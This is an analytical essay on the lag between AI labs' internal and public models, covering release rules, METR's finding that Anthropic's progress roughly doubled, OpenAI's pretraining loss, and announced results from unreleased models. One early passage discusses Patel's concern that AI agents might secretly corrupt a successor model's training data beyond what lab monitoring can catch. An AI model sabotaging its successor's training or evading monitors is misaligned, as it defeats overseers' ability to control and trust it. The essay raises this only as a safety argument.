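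Patel and Redwood Research disagree less than they appear to, because both expect a lab with a secure lead to hold back more. Redwood expects shorter lags in the near term, while labs are competing closely, whereas Patel is writing about what happens as AI takes over more of the research. The main question is whether any lab already has a secure lead. OpenAI's claim in September to have overtaken Anthropic suggests close competition. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, largely because of AI, suggests a move towards the conditions in which both expect more secrecy.

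The cases in the table aren't enough to tell whether labs now hold models for more or less time before release, because most of the long lags are from 2022 to 2024 and the short ones from 2026 are incomplete. The best reading is that labs now release models sooner, when they release them at all, but may be keeping back a growing number of strong models.

### Patel's 90-day rule

Amodei has proposed barring labs from using a new model to help develop a more capable one for a period after training, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. Patel's rule adds public access during this waiting period. A lab could still spend as long as it liked on safeguards before releasing a model.

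He mainly argues that using an untrustworthy model to build its successor is more dangerous than selling it. If a lab's monitoring can't catch the model helping a customer make a bioweapon, he argues, it can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. Before using the model for AI research, a lab must therefore solve every problem it would have to solve for a public release, along with others.

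That step is open to question because a public model has to withstand many strangers, some of whom will try every trick to get dangerous help from it, while a lab's own researchers mostly won't. Safeguards against hostile users overlap with safeguards against a hostile model, but a lab could plausibly be good at one and bad at the other. AdamYedidia, who otherwise finds Patel's case very convincing, also suggests that a public period without trouble may not be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research.

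Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which labs could use only publicly released models for their internal research. The rule has no waiting period, so a lab could release a model and use it to start building its successor the same day.

Amodei's proposal would let a lab keep a new model private for the whole waiting period, so it gives the lab no direct reason to release sooner. Under Patel's or Brinton's rule, each month a lab delays release would also delay its use of the model for its most valuable purpose by a month. Either rule would give labs a strong reason to release quickly, and would probably slow the advance of the internal frontier too.

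Under either rule, the best public model could still be weaker than the best internal one. A lab could hold back a model for work other than AI research, such as mathematics or chip design. Patel also suggests that it might be sensible for public versions to refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. Since METR's tests include machine-learning tasks, a public version that refused some of them could score well below the model the lab was using.

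### A gap in months and a gap in capability

Brinton used METR's chart to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about five points on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Counting the period when Fable was unavailable raises the average to 5.4.

The length of a five-point gap in months depends on the rate of progress. Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, and at that pace the gap puts the public about 4.4 months behind. At twice that pace, which is close to what METR estimated for Anthropic by October, the public is about 2.2 months behind. Both figures include the wait between releases as well as the time each model spent in the lab before its own release, so neither is a direct estimate of the release lag.

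*My picture of the present in AI*, written at the start of April 2026, gives rough time horizons at an 80% success rate. It puts the best public models at a bit over an hour and guesses that the best internal ones had reached a bit under two hours. The gap is less than one doubling, or less than 3.6 months of progress at the recent rate. The author made the guess about internal models before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and revised some views afterwards.

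The same essay raises the possibility that Anthropic's best public models were more useful to engineers than OpenAI's best internal ones. One lab's lag affects the overall gap only if that lab's unreleased models are better than everyone else's public ones. If the leading lab holds its models for one month and a rival a year behind holds its own for six, the average lag is 3.5 months. But just after the leader releases a model, the best internal models are only one month ahead of the best public ones.

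### Late releases and models that never come out

While a lab is holding a model, outsiders usually can't tell whether it will come out next month or never. A late model will still raise the public record eventually, so a forecaster can allow for it with a longer lag. If the lab never releases the model, the public record stands until someone releases another model that beats it.

A lab can also offer products built on a model without releasing the model itself. According to Mills, one solution under discussion is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders such products for business, science and mathematics. Redwood Research expects more of these products anyway because they earn higher margins, and warns that users often can't see what the underlying model is doing. Customers could then get answers from a very strong model that evaluators couldn't run their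 standard tests on.

Labs can also publish a model's results without giving access to it. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outsiders who couldn't use it could still read its test scores and learn roughly how capable it was. This ended much of the wait for forecasters trying to estimate the internal frontier, but companies that wanted to build on the best model still had to wait for access.

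## What changes when unreleased models are added to the graph

Anthropic scores both its released and unreleased models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. Parts of the graph have become public since April 2026, and they give outsiders their best view of how fast one lab's most capable internal models are improving.

Adding an unreleased model to a graph that plots models by release date can make steady progress look like acceleration. The unreleased model has no release date, so a forecaster has to use the date when the lab's staff could first use it. Suppose a lab's scores rise by 15 points a year and it releases each model three months after staff get access. The released models all appear three months late, so the unreleased one sits 3.75 points above their line. METR avoided this in its graph of Anthropic's models by dating all of them, released or not, by when most employees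 could use them, so a change in the release lag can't distort the trend.

### Why AECI values don't match Epoch's

The AECI works like the ECI, but Anthropic includes benchmarks that nobody outside the company can run. The zero point and the unit of each index are also arbitrary. Even if the two indexes measured exactly the same ability, their values would be related by

$$\text{AECI} = p + q \cdot \text{ECI}$$

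for some constants $p$ and $q$. A lab that gains $s$ points a year on one index would gain $qs$ on the other. Epoch AI puts the growth of the public frontier at 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, and Anthropic's recent pace is about 29 AECI points a year, but it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as the public frontier. Ratios on a single index are safer, because the constants cancel:

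$$\frac{q\,s_{\text{late}}}{q\,s_{\text{early}}} = \frac{s_{\text{late}}}{s_{\text{early}}}$$

In practice the two indexes don't measure quite the same ability. A model that is unusually good at the tasks in Anthropic's private benchmarks will rank higher on the AECI than on the ECI, and no choice of $p$ and $q$ can correct for that.

AECI figures published in different months may also differ. In April, Anthropic calculated its earlier pace as 15.5 to 15.7 points a year, while Brinton got 13.6 from METR's November graph for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. They may have used different models, or the scores may have changed when Anthropic re-estimated the index.

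### The Mythos Preview jump

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, with access restricted to selected organisations, it also published an AECI graph in the model's system card (the document in which a lab describes a model and its tests). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that part of the card, explains how Anthropic looked for an acceleration. The company split the trend at an earlier model, fitted one line to each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The answer depended heavily on where it made the split:

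| Model at the split | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Mythos Preview came out about two months after Opus 4.6. At a slope of 67.4 points a year, that is a gain of about 11 points, which would have taken between eight and nine months at the earlier pace. But that slope depends on a single new model. If Mythos Preview's score were three points too high, the true slope from Opus 4.6 would be about 49 points a year.

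An error of that size was possible because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. With a slope of 1, the index's formula gives an expected score of 95% for a model three units above a benchmark's difficulty and 98% for a model four units above, so small errors in scores this high cause large errors in the ability estimate.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that outside estimates on Epoch's public index put Mythos Preview roughly on trend. There are several explanations for the disagreement, and some of them could be true at the same time.

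Mythos Preview may simply have been a much larger model. Its price was about five times that of Opus, which suggests it was about five times the size. Moving to a larger class of model gives a lab a gain it can't repeat every few months, so the trend line would jump and then continue at its old slope. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, stayed on the old Opus trend, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 to imitate Mythos, and the Opus trend might have slowed without that help, which weakens this evidence.

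The company's later statements about computing power complicate the idea. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, including models that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes this as contrary to the industry's assumptions. Mythos could still be an exception, since McCandlish said "most" rather than all.

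If Anthropic was catching up with other labs, that would explain why the two indexes disagree. Anthropic had been behind the industry's frontier on the public ECI, so a model far above its own earlier line could still be close to the line for all labs. The choice of benchmarks could also explain the disagreement. Mythos was especially far ahead on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps, so it would score higher on an index with more agentic coding tests.

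The remaining possibility was that Anthropic's progress had really sped up. One model wasn't enough to tell in April, because a one-time jump and a steeper slope look the same until there are more models to plot.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had data on those later models when it published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while preparing to list its shares, had invited METR to examine its internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they had about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI.

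METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR had access to records and people. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on scores that Anthropic had produced.

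Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed these details because they could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since an explanation of why a lab has sped up would be useful to its rivals, but without the details readers have to trust METR on the most important points.

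Readers can see mainly the AECI graph. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the year to October 2026 brought almost as much progress as two years at the old pace.

The interval understates the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give factors from 1.1, which would be barely noticeable, to 2.9, which would put almost three years of progress into one. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

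With models from all developers included, the estimate drops to 1.4. METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores are too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

The choice of period may be another, simpler cause. The public frontier had already sped up in 2024, led by OpenAI's reasoning models, so much of the baseline for all developers was already fast. A later speed-up at one company therefore raises the combined slope by a smaller factor.

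METR's overall estimate that the pace had doubled also took account of the redacted evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results, so it may not carry over to messier work.

### A jump or a steeper slope

A jump alone could have produced much of the apparent acceleration. Mythos Preview arrived about halfway through the year that METR compared with the earlier period. By the April figures, it gained about 8.6 points more than two months at the old pace would have brought. When a jump of $J$ points occurs halfway through a period of length $T$, and the scores are evenly spaced, an ordinary straight line through that period is too steep by

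$$\frac{1.5\,J}{T}$$

With $J$ = 8.6 and $T$ = one year, this adds 12.9 points a year to the true slope of 15.7. The fitted slope is then 28.6, or 1.8 times the old one, although the pace is the same before and after the jump. If the new line has to start where the old one ended, the ratio is 1.6. Both ratios are uncomfortably close to METR's 1.9.

Scores from the models that came after Mythos Preview can help show which of the two explanations is right. If there was only a jump, scores should climb by 15.7 points a year from the new, higher level. If the slope has changed to 29 points a year, they should rise above that forecast by about 1.1 points more each month. The difference would be hard to see in noisy scores after two months, but it would be almost seven points after six.

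The unreleased models matter so much to METR's conclusion because they are the newest points, where the two forecasts differ most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. Once the unreleased models are added, that argument no longer works, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

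METR's graph labels these models "Model 2", "Model 3 Early", "Model 4" and so on. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that some of them are other versions of models that Anthropic released, because Model 2 and Model 3 Early share dates with public models. The two differ from those public models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If the guess is right, these versions add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Model 4 scores so well that dprkay thinks it belongs to the larger Mythos family.

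The same post re-fits METR's graph in several ways. When dprkay allows both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. In another version, the slope changes ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got the early Mythos Preview, to give the model time to affect research, and the ratio is 1.69. Most of the acceleration therefore remains when the fit includes a jump, but it is smaller than METR's main estimate.

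For a six-month forecast, it helps to convert each ratio into months of progress at the earlier pace. This avoids having to interpret AECI points:

| What the forecaster assumes | Speed relative to the earlier pace | Next six months, in months of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| A jump at Mythos, then the old slope | 1.0 | 6 |
| dprkay, jump and new slope | 1.63 | 9.8 |
| dprkay, new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 | 10.1 |
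| METR's main fit | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| METR's 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 9 to 16.8 |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 6.6 to 17.4 |

The choice between dprkay's re-fits and METR's main fit changes the forecast by less than two months of earlier progress, and the other analysis choices change it much more.

Without the larger Mythos models, dprkay gets a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models alone. These trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may be training the smaller models to imitate Mythos, in which case their progress will slow once they catch up. A forecaster who extended the steeper line would then overestimate how fast the frontier is advancing.

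dprkay's own best guess is that Anthropic was moving about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached two. The evidence is thin for so specific a history. The error bars are wide, and dprkay also considers it possible that the pattern is noise that happens to match what people already expected.

Anthropic has since published graphs that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The November model has an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026). According to a reply there, the result is on trend because the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have led to about 185 by mid-November. This is a fairly weak test because it compares one model with a pace estimated from only two,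 but the result postdates METR's visit and shows no sign of a return to the old slope.

The 6.9-point gap equals just under three months of progress at 29 points a year. If Anthropic releases the November model within six months, the public frontier can rise by that much without further research.

### Whether the steeper slope will get steeper still

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI is now the main cause, better models should speed up research further, and a forecast with a constant slope will be too low. For example, if the acceleration factor rose steadily from 1.9 to 3 over the next six months, those months would bring as much progress as 14.7 months at the earlier pace, compared with 11.4 if the factor stayed at 1.9.

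Another explanation is that Anthropic's slope may have doubled once, as OpenAI's did earlier, which would lead to a straight line from then on. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now covers METR's assessment, points out that the slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed constant. That change came with reasoning models such as o1. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025, when it was visible on the ordinary ECI without any internal models.

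This account fits the timing well and explains why the industry's frontier hasn't doubled its speed twice. It doesn't refute METR's judgment about October 2026, because METR agrees that non-AI factors mattered at the start. The disagreement is over what kept the pace high a year later, and METR's evidence on that question is redacted. There was no consensus even inside Anthropic. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, while another preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

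Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. Let algorithms supply a share $a$ of the original growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate while total growth doubles, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

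$$\frac{2-(1-a)}{a} = 1+\frac{1}{a}$$

This is 3 if algorithms supplied half of the growth and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds, matching Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out faster as research accelerates, so Cotra raises her rough estimate to 10. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. That is close to Cotra's figure but only weak support for it, because METR considered the answers very loose evidence and people often misjudge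 their own productivity.

Cotra's reasoning also implies that the pace may not stay doubled. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so the help from AI has to grow just to maintain that pace. The slope steepens only if the help grows faster than the difficulty.

OpenAI's data give some reason for doubt. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's models are close enough to Anthropic's that OpenAI should show a similar speed-up. Researchers at OpenAI had increased their use of AI about tenfold since July, and code per person had risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If experiments are the scarce input, as in Cotra's model, writing code faster helps less than it seems. But researchers may be running better experiments, which a count wouldn't show.

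### Anthropic's public and private estimates

METR's companion review shows how much a reader can miss from a lab's public summary alone. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

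METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was therefore correct, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A forecaster who read the public wording and assumed 1.5 would have expected the next six months to bring nine months of progress at the earlier pace, while 1.97 implies almost twelve.

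According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to list its shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. METR was more cautious, judging it only plausible that the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

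### Google's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) from the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One released model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

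Google was therefore treating Argon as a jump, much as some outsiders had treated Mythos Preview. If so, its later models should improve at the old rate from a higher level. The company's later statements fit this less well. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. A steady index through October doesn't rule out a change in November.

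Steady progress at one lab also wouldn't guarantee steady progress at the frontier, because the frontier is set by whichever lab is ahead. Suppose a lab gaining 15 points a year on a common scale is five points ahead of a rival gaining 29. The rival takes the lead after a little over four months, and in six months the frontier rises by 9.5 points, instead of the 7.5 that a forecaster would get by extending the original leader's line. Google's index is therefore better evidence about Google's next models than about the best model anywhere.

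### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, graphs how well successive models predict text at the end of pretraining, before they are trained to follow instructions or reason. 机器之心 reports that the graph runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November.

The usual measure is the loss. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word fragment that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ positions

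$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{loss}}$$

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which means it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower values are better for both measures. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, so its values can't be compared directly with another lab's losses on other text.

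In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have suggested a slowdown. In a simple version, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a fixed percentage each time compute grows tenfold. If that percentage is 11 and compute grows tenfold every year, a removable loss of 1.00 becomes 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.70, so the yearly improvement shrinks even though compute keeps growing at the same rate.

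The sudden fall in loss is strong evidence that something in OpenAI's pretraining changed, but it doesn't mean capability is growing seven times faster, because a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in the length of task a model can complete. The test text is also all code, so the results may overstate how much the models improved at predicting other kinds of text.

Kaplan stresses that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what they need for science problems and coding. Anthropic's own graph seems to offer an example, since a reply in Lifland's thread interprets it as showing that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining. If so, any difference in capability between them came from later training, and pretraining loss would show no progress.

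Loss gives earlier notice than the AECI because a lab can measure it before the model is finished. Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. GPT-4 was released about seven months after its pretraining ended. At that pace, every model released in the next six months would already have finished pretraining, and OpenAI's November model might not be released until June 2027. With a shorter delay, that model could be released well within the forecast period, as could models that haven't yet finished pretraining. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a great many further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but many of them would reach the public only after a six-month forecast made now had ended.

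## What an announced result from an unreleased model shows

Labs rarely publish index scores or loss curves for unreleased models, which outsiders can't freely test. More often they announce a single achievement, such as a record test score or the solution to a famous mathematical problem. Such an *announced result* is evidence that at least one model did a particular task by a particular date, with some amount of computing and some number of attempts.

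An announced result from an unreleased model puts a lower bound on what the lab's best internal model can do. The lab may have a stronger model than the one it announced, and the announced model may have been able to do the task for months. But the result shows only what the model can do at its best. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years. Forecasters learned that such a model existed by that date, but not how often it would solve a similar problem or whether it was any better than public models at writing software.

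### Successes without the failures

Labs choose what to announce, and they mostly choose successes. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians comment on OpenAI's result. One of them, Daniel Litt, points out that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models through entire lists of problems and solving some portion of them. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving each of $n$ problems, and the chances are independent, then the chance that it solves at least one is

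$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro, a public model, solves minor open problems 0.4% of the time in a single attempt. At that rate, one attempt at each of 700 problems has a 94% chance of producing at least one solution. A lab could then truthfully announce that its model had solved an open problem, even though the model fails, on average, in 249 of every 250 attempts.

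Repeated attempts at one problem have a similar effect if each attempt has an independent 0.4% chance of success. A thousand attempts would then have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Rybin suspects that the model instead solves a few problems fairly reliably and the rest hardly ever, in which case repetition helps much less. A forecaster would want to know which is true of an announced result, because a customer who tries once will rarely succeed where the lab needed a thousand attempts.

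Some teams publish how many problems they tried. The Google figures below come from Quanta Magazine's article *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. AI developers now use these problems, left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, as an informal benchmark.

| Test | Problems tried | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team led by Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4, plus 9 that turned out to have forgotten solutions | 0.6% |
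| OpenAI on the First Proof challenge, February 2026 | 10 | At least 5, by OpenAI's estimate | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, unit distance announcement, May 2026 | "A collection", size not given | At least 1 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, ten results from Astra, August 2026 | Not given | At least 10 | Unknown |

The shares aren't comparable. The First Proof problems all had solutions that their authors had withheld, whereas the Google teams worked on problems listed as open. The May team also tried only problems that someone had already written out in formal logic, so the rise from 0.6% to 2.5% doesn't measure four months of progress. Still, each share gives some indication of typical performance, which a list of ten successes can't. When OpenAI announced the Astra results, the programmer Willison (2026) noted the lack of information about how many problems the company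 had tried and failed to solve.

OpenAI investigated how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but only after it had verified the proof. When a lab chooses a problem because a model has solved it, the success rate on that problem will be higher than the rate on the problems the lab started with.

### Cost, human help and performance elsewhere

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens (the word fragments a model processes) needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. This probably leaves out failed runs. If the model solved one problem in 40 and each try cost $200, each solution cost $8,000 once failures are counted. Costs also differ widely between announcements. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses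 in cryptography.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a cost that the lab hasn't published. OpenAI published about 120 pages of summarised reasoning for the unit distance proof. Rybin assumes that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, or 2,400 pages, which is at most one to two million tokens. Those tokens would cost no more than about $100 at the highest price Rybin knew of for running a single model, and $540 at the price of GPT-5.5 Pro. The estimate covers only the successful run, and the factor of 20 is a guess, but even a tenfold error would leave the run affordable for a university department. Results this cheap can become routine soon after the lab releases the model, but expensive ones may have to wait until computing gets cheaper, because labs don't have to sell customers as much computing per question as they use themselves.

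The amount of human help also varies. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives an unusually open account of it. Staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented, and passed drafts between it and ChatGPT. For some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI first believed six of its ten proofs were probably right and later withdrew one. The model was also still training, and it solved two problems at first and at least three more over the following days. Forecasts of what AI can do unattended should give a result like this less weight than the unit distance proof, whose mathematics a model produced "in one shot", according to Alon and colleagues. People then worked with Codex to improve the explanation.

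An announced result is often least informative about the model's performance on other tasks. Astra had produced ten important mathematical results before its release, but Willison (2026) reports that it scored 61 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. That was level with OpenAI's existing GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. On the tester's index for coding agents, Astra beat Sol by two points. A forecast that assumed an equally large jump in general ability from the ten proofs would have been too high. The proofs were a better guide to Astra's performance on other mathematics. OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of difficult mathematical problems.

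### The o3 preview and the o3 that people could use

OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented case of a lab announcing a model before releasing it. The company presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a model of the same name on 16 April 2025. Both the announced and released versions have scores on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, and FrontierMath consists of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians.

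ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how the nonprofit behind the puzzles tested the preview on 100 tasks that it keeps mostly private. At OpenAI's direction, it ran the model with two amounts of computing power, one 172 times the other. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the first results for the released model, and its *Which AI reasoning model is best* adds a later score for that model's highest reasoning setting.

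| Benchmark and model | Computing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, preview | 6 samples and about 335,000 tokens a task | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1, preview | 1,024 samples and about 57 million tokens a task | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1, released o3 | Low reasoning setting | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, released o3 | Medium | 53% |
| ARC-AGI-1, released o3 | High, about $0.50 a task | 60.8% |
| FrontierMath, preview | Not given | 25.2% |
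| FrontierMath, released o3 | Not given | About 10% |

On ARC-AGI-1, using 172 times as much computing roughly halved the preview's failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The cost is hard to estimate because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize first put the smaller run at about $200 a task, based on the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, and later at $26, based on the price of o3-pro. By the lower estimate, the larger run still cost $4,560 a task, compared with the roughly $5 a task that ARC Prize could pay a person.

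OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The preview handled only text, while the released model also accepted images. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set but hadn't trained the released model directly on that data. It also tuned the released model for chat and other products, and offered customers less computing power per question. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said in a livestream that the released version was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and speed, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

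Several of these changes happened together, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop came from each. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the December score on FrontierMath as 25.2%, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports Epoch AI's own result of about 10% in April. The benchmark also changed between the two results, growing from 180 problems to 290. OpenAI had paid for its development, which the public learned only on the day of the o3 announcement. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admitted that it hadn't explained OpenAI's rights to the data at that point, so forecasters couldn't yet judge how independent the test was.

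The released model also gives a small example of selection within a single test. When ARC Prize first ran it at the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before failing or timing out, and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this score off its leaderboard because too few tasks had come back, and warned that earlier answers were more often correct. The later score was 60.8%.

The preview's 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 was good evidence that a large gain was coming, but it was 15 to 35 points higher than what customers got in April, depending on the reasoning setting. A forecast that ignored the announcement would have been further off. The best GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, so a line through their scores would have missed almost all of the rise to 41% or more.

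### When announcements gave early notice

In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that three people had worked on it for two months, using general-purpose training methods. The model's answer to the sixth problem was that it couldn't solve it.

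It is hard to say when the public got a model this good at mathematics, but 4 January 2026 is a reasonable marker. By then Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university, had used the public GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an open Erdős problem. Quanta Magazine reports that they had learned to word their prompts so that the model would treat the problem as easier than it was. Solving one minor research problem is a different test from a timed competition, and a public model may have reached Olympiad level earlier without anyone showing it. Still, the case suggests that the July announcement came no more than about six months before the public had a comparable model.

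The unit distance result came from the internal frontier at a time when it didn't look far ahead in this field. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, had been surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates with public models were getting most of the new results, rather than labs with stronger internal ones. The problem asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum, $u(n)$, grows only slightly faster than $n$ itself:

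$$u(n) \le n^{1+o(1)}$$

where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for infinitely many $n$, with a fixed $\delta$ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

The kind of problem affected what the result implied about the model's ability. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, first thought that the model had proved the conjecture and was relieved to learn that the result was a disproof. In the essays by Alon and colleagues, he explains that a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He didn't claim that this had happened. Bloom adds that most human effort had probably gone into proving the conjecture, so few people had looked hard for a counterexample. Gowers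 nevertheless bet that models would soon solve many problems that would be harder to explain away.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, including new theorems and counterexamples. Astra's phased release began 33 days later, so forecasters had about a month's notice. The release lag was at least 33 days, because OpenAI staff already had some version of the model when the results were announced.

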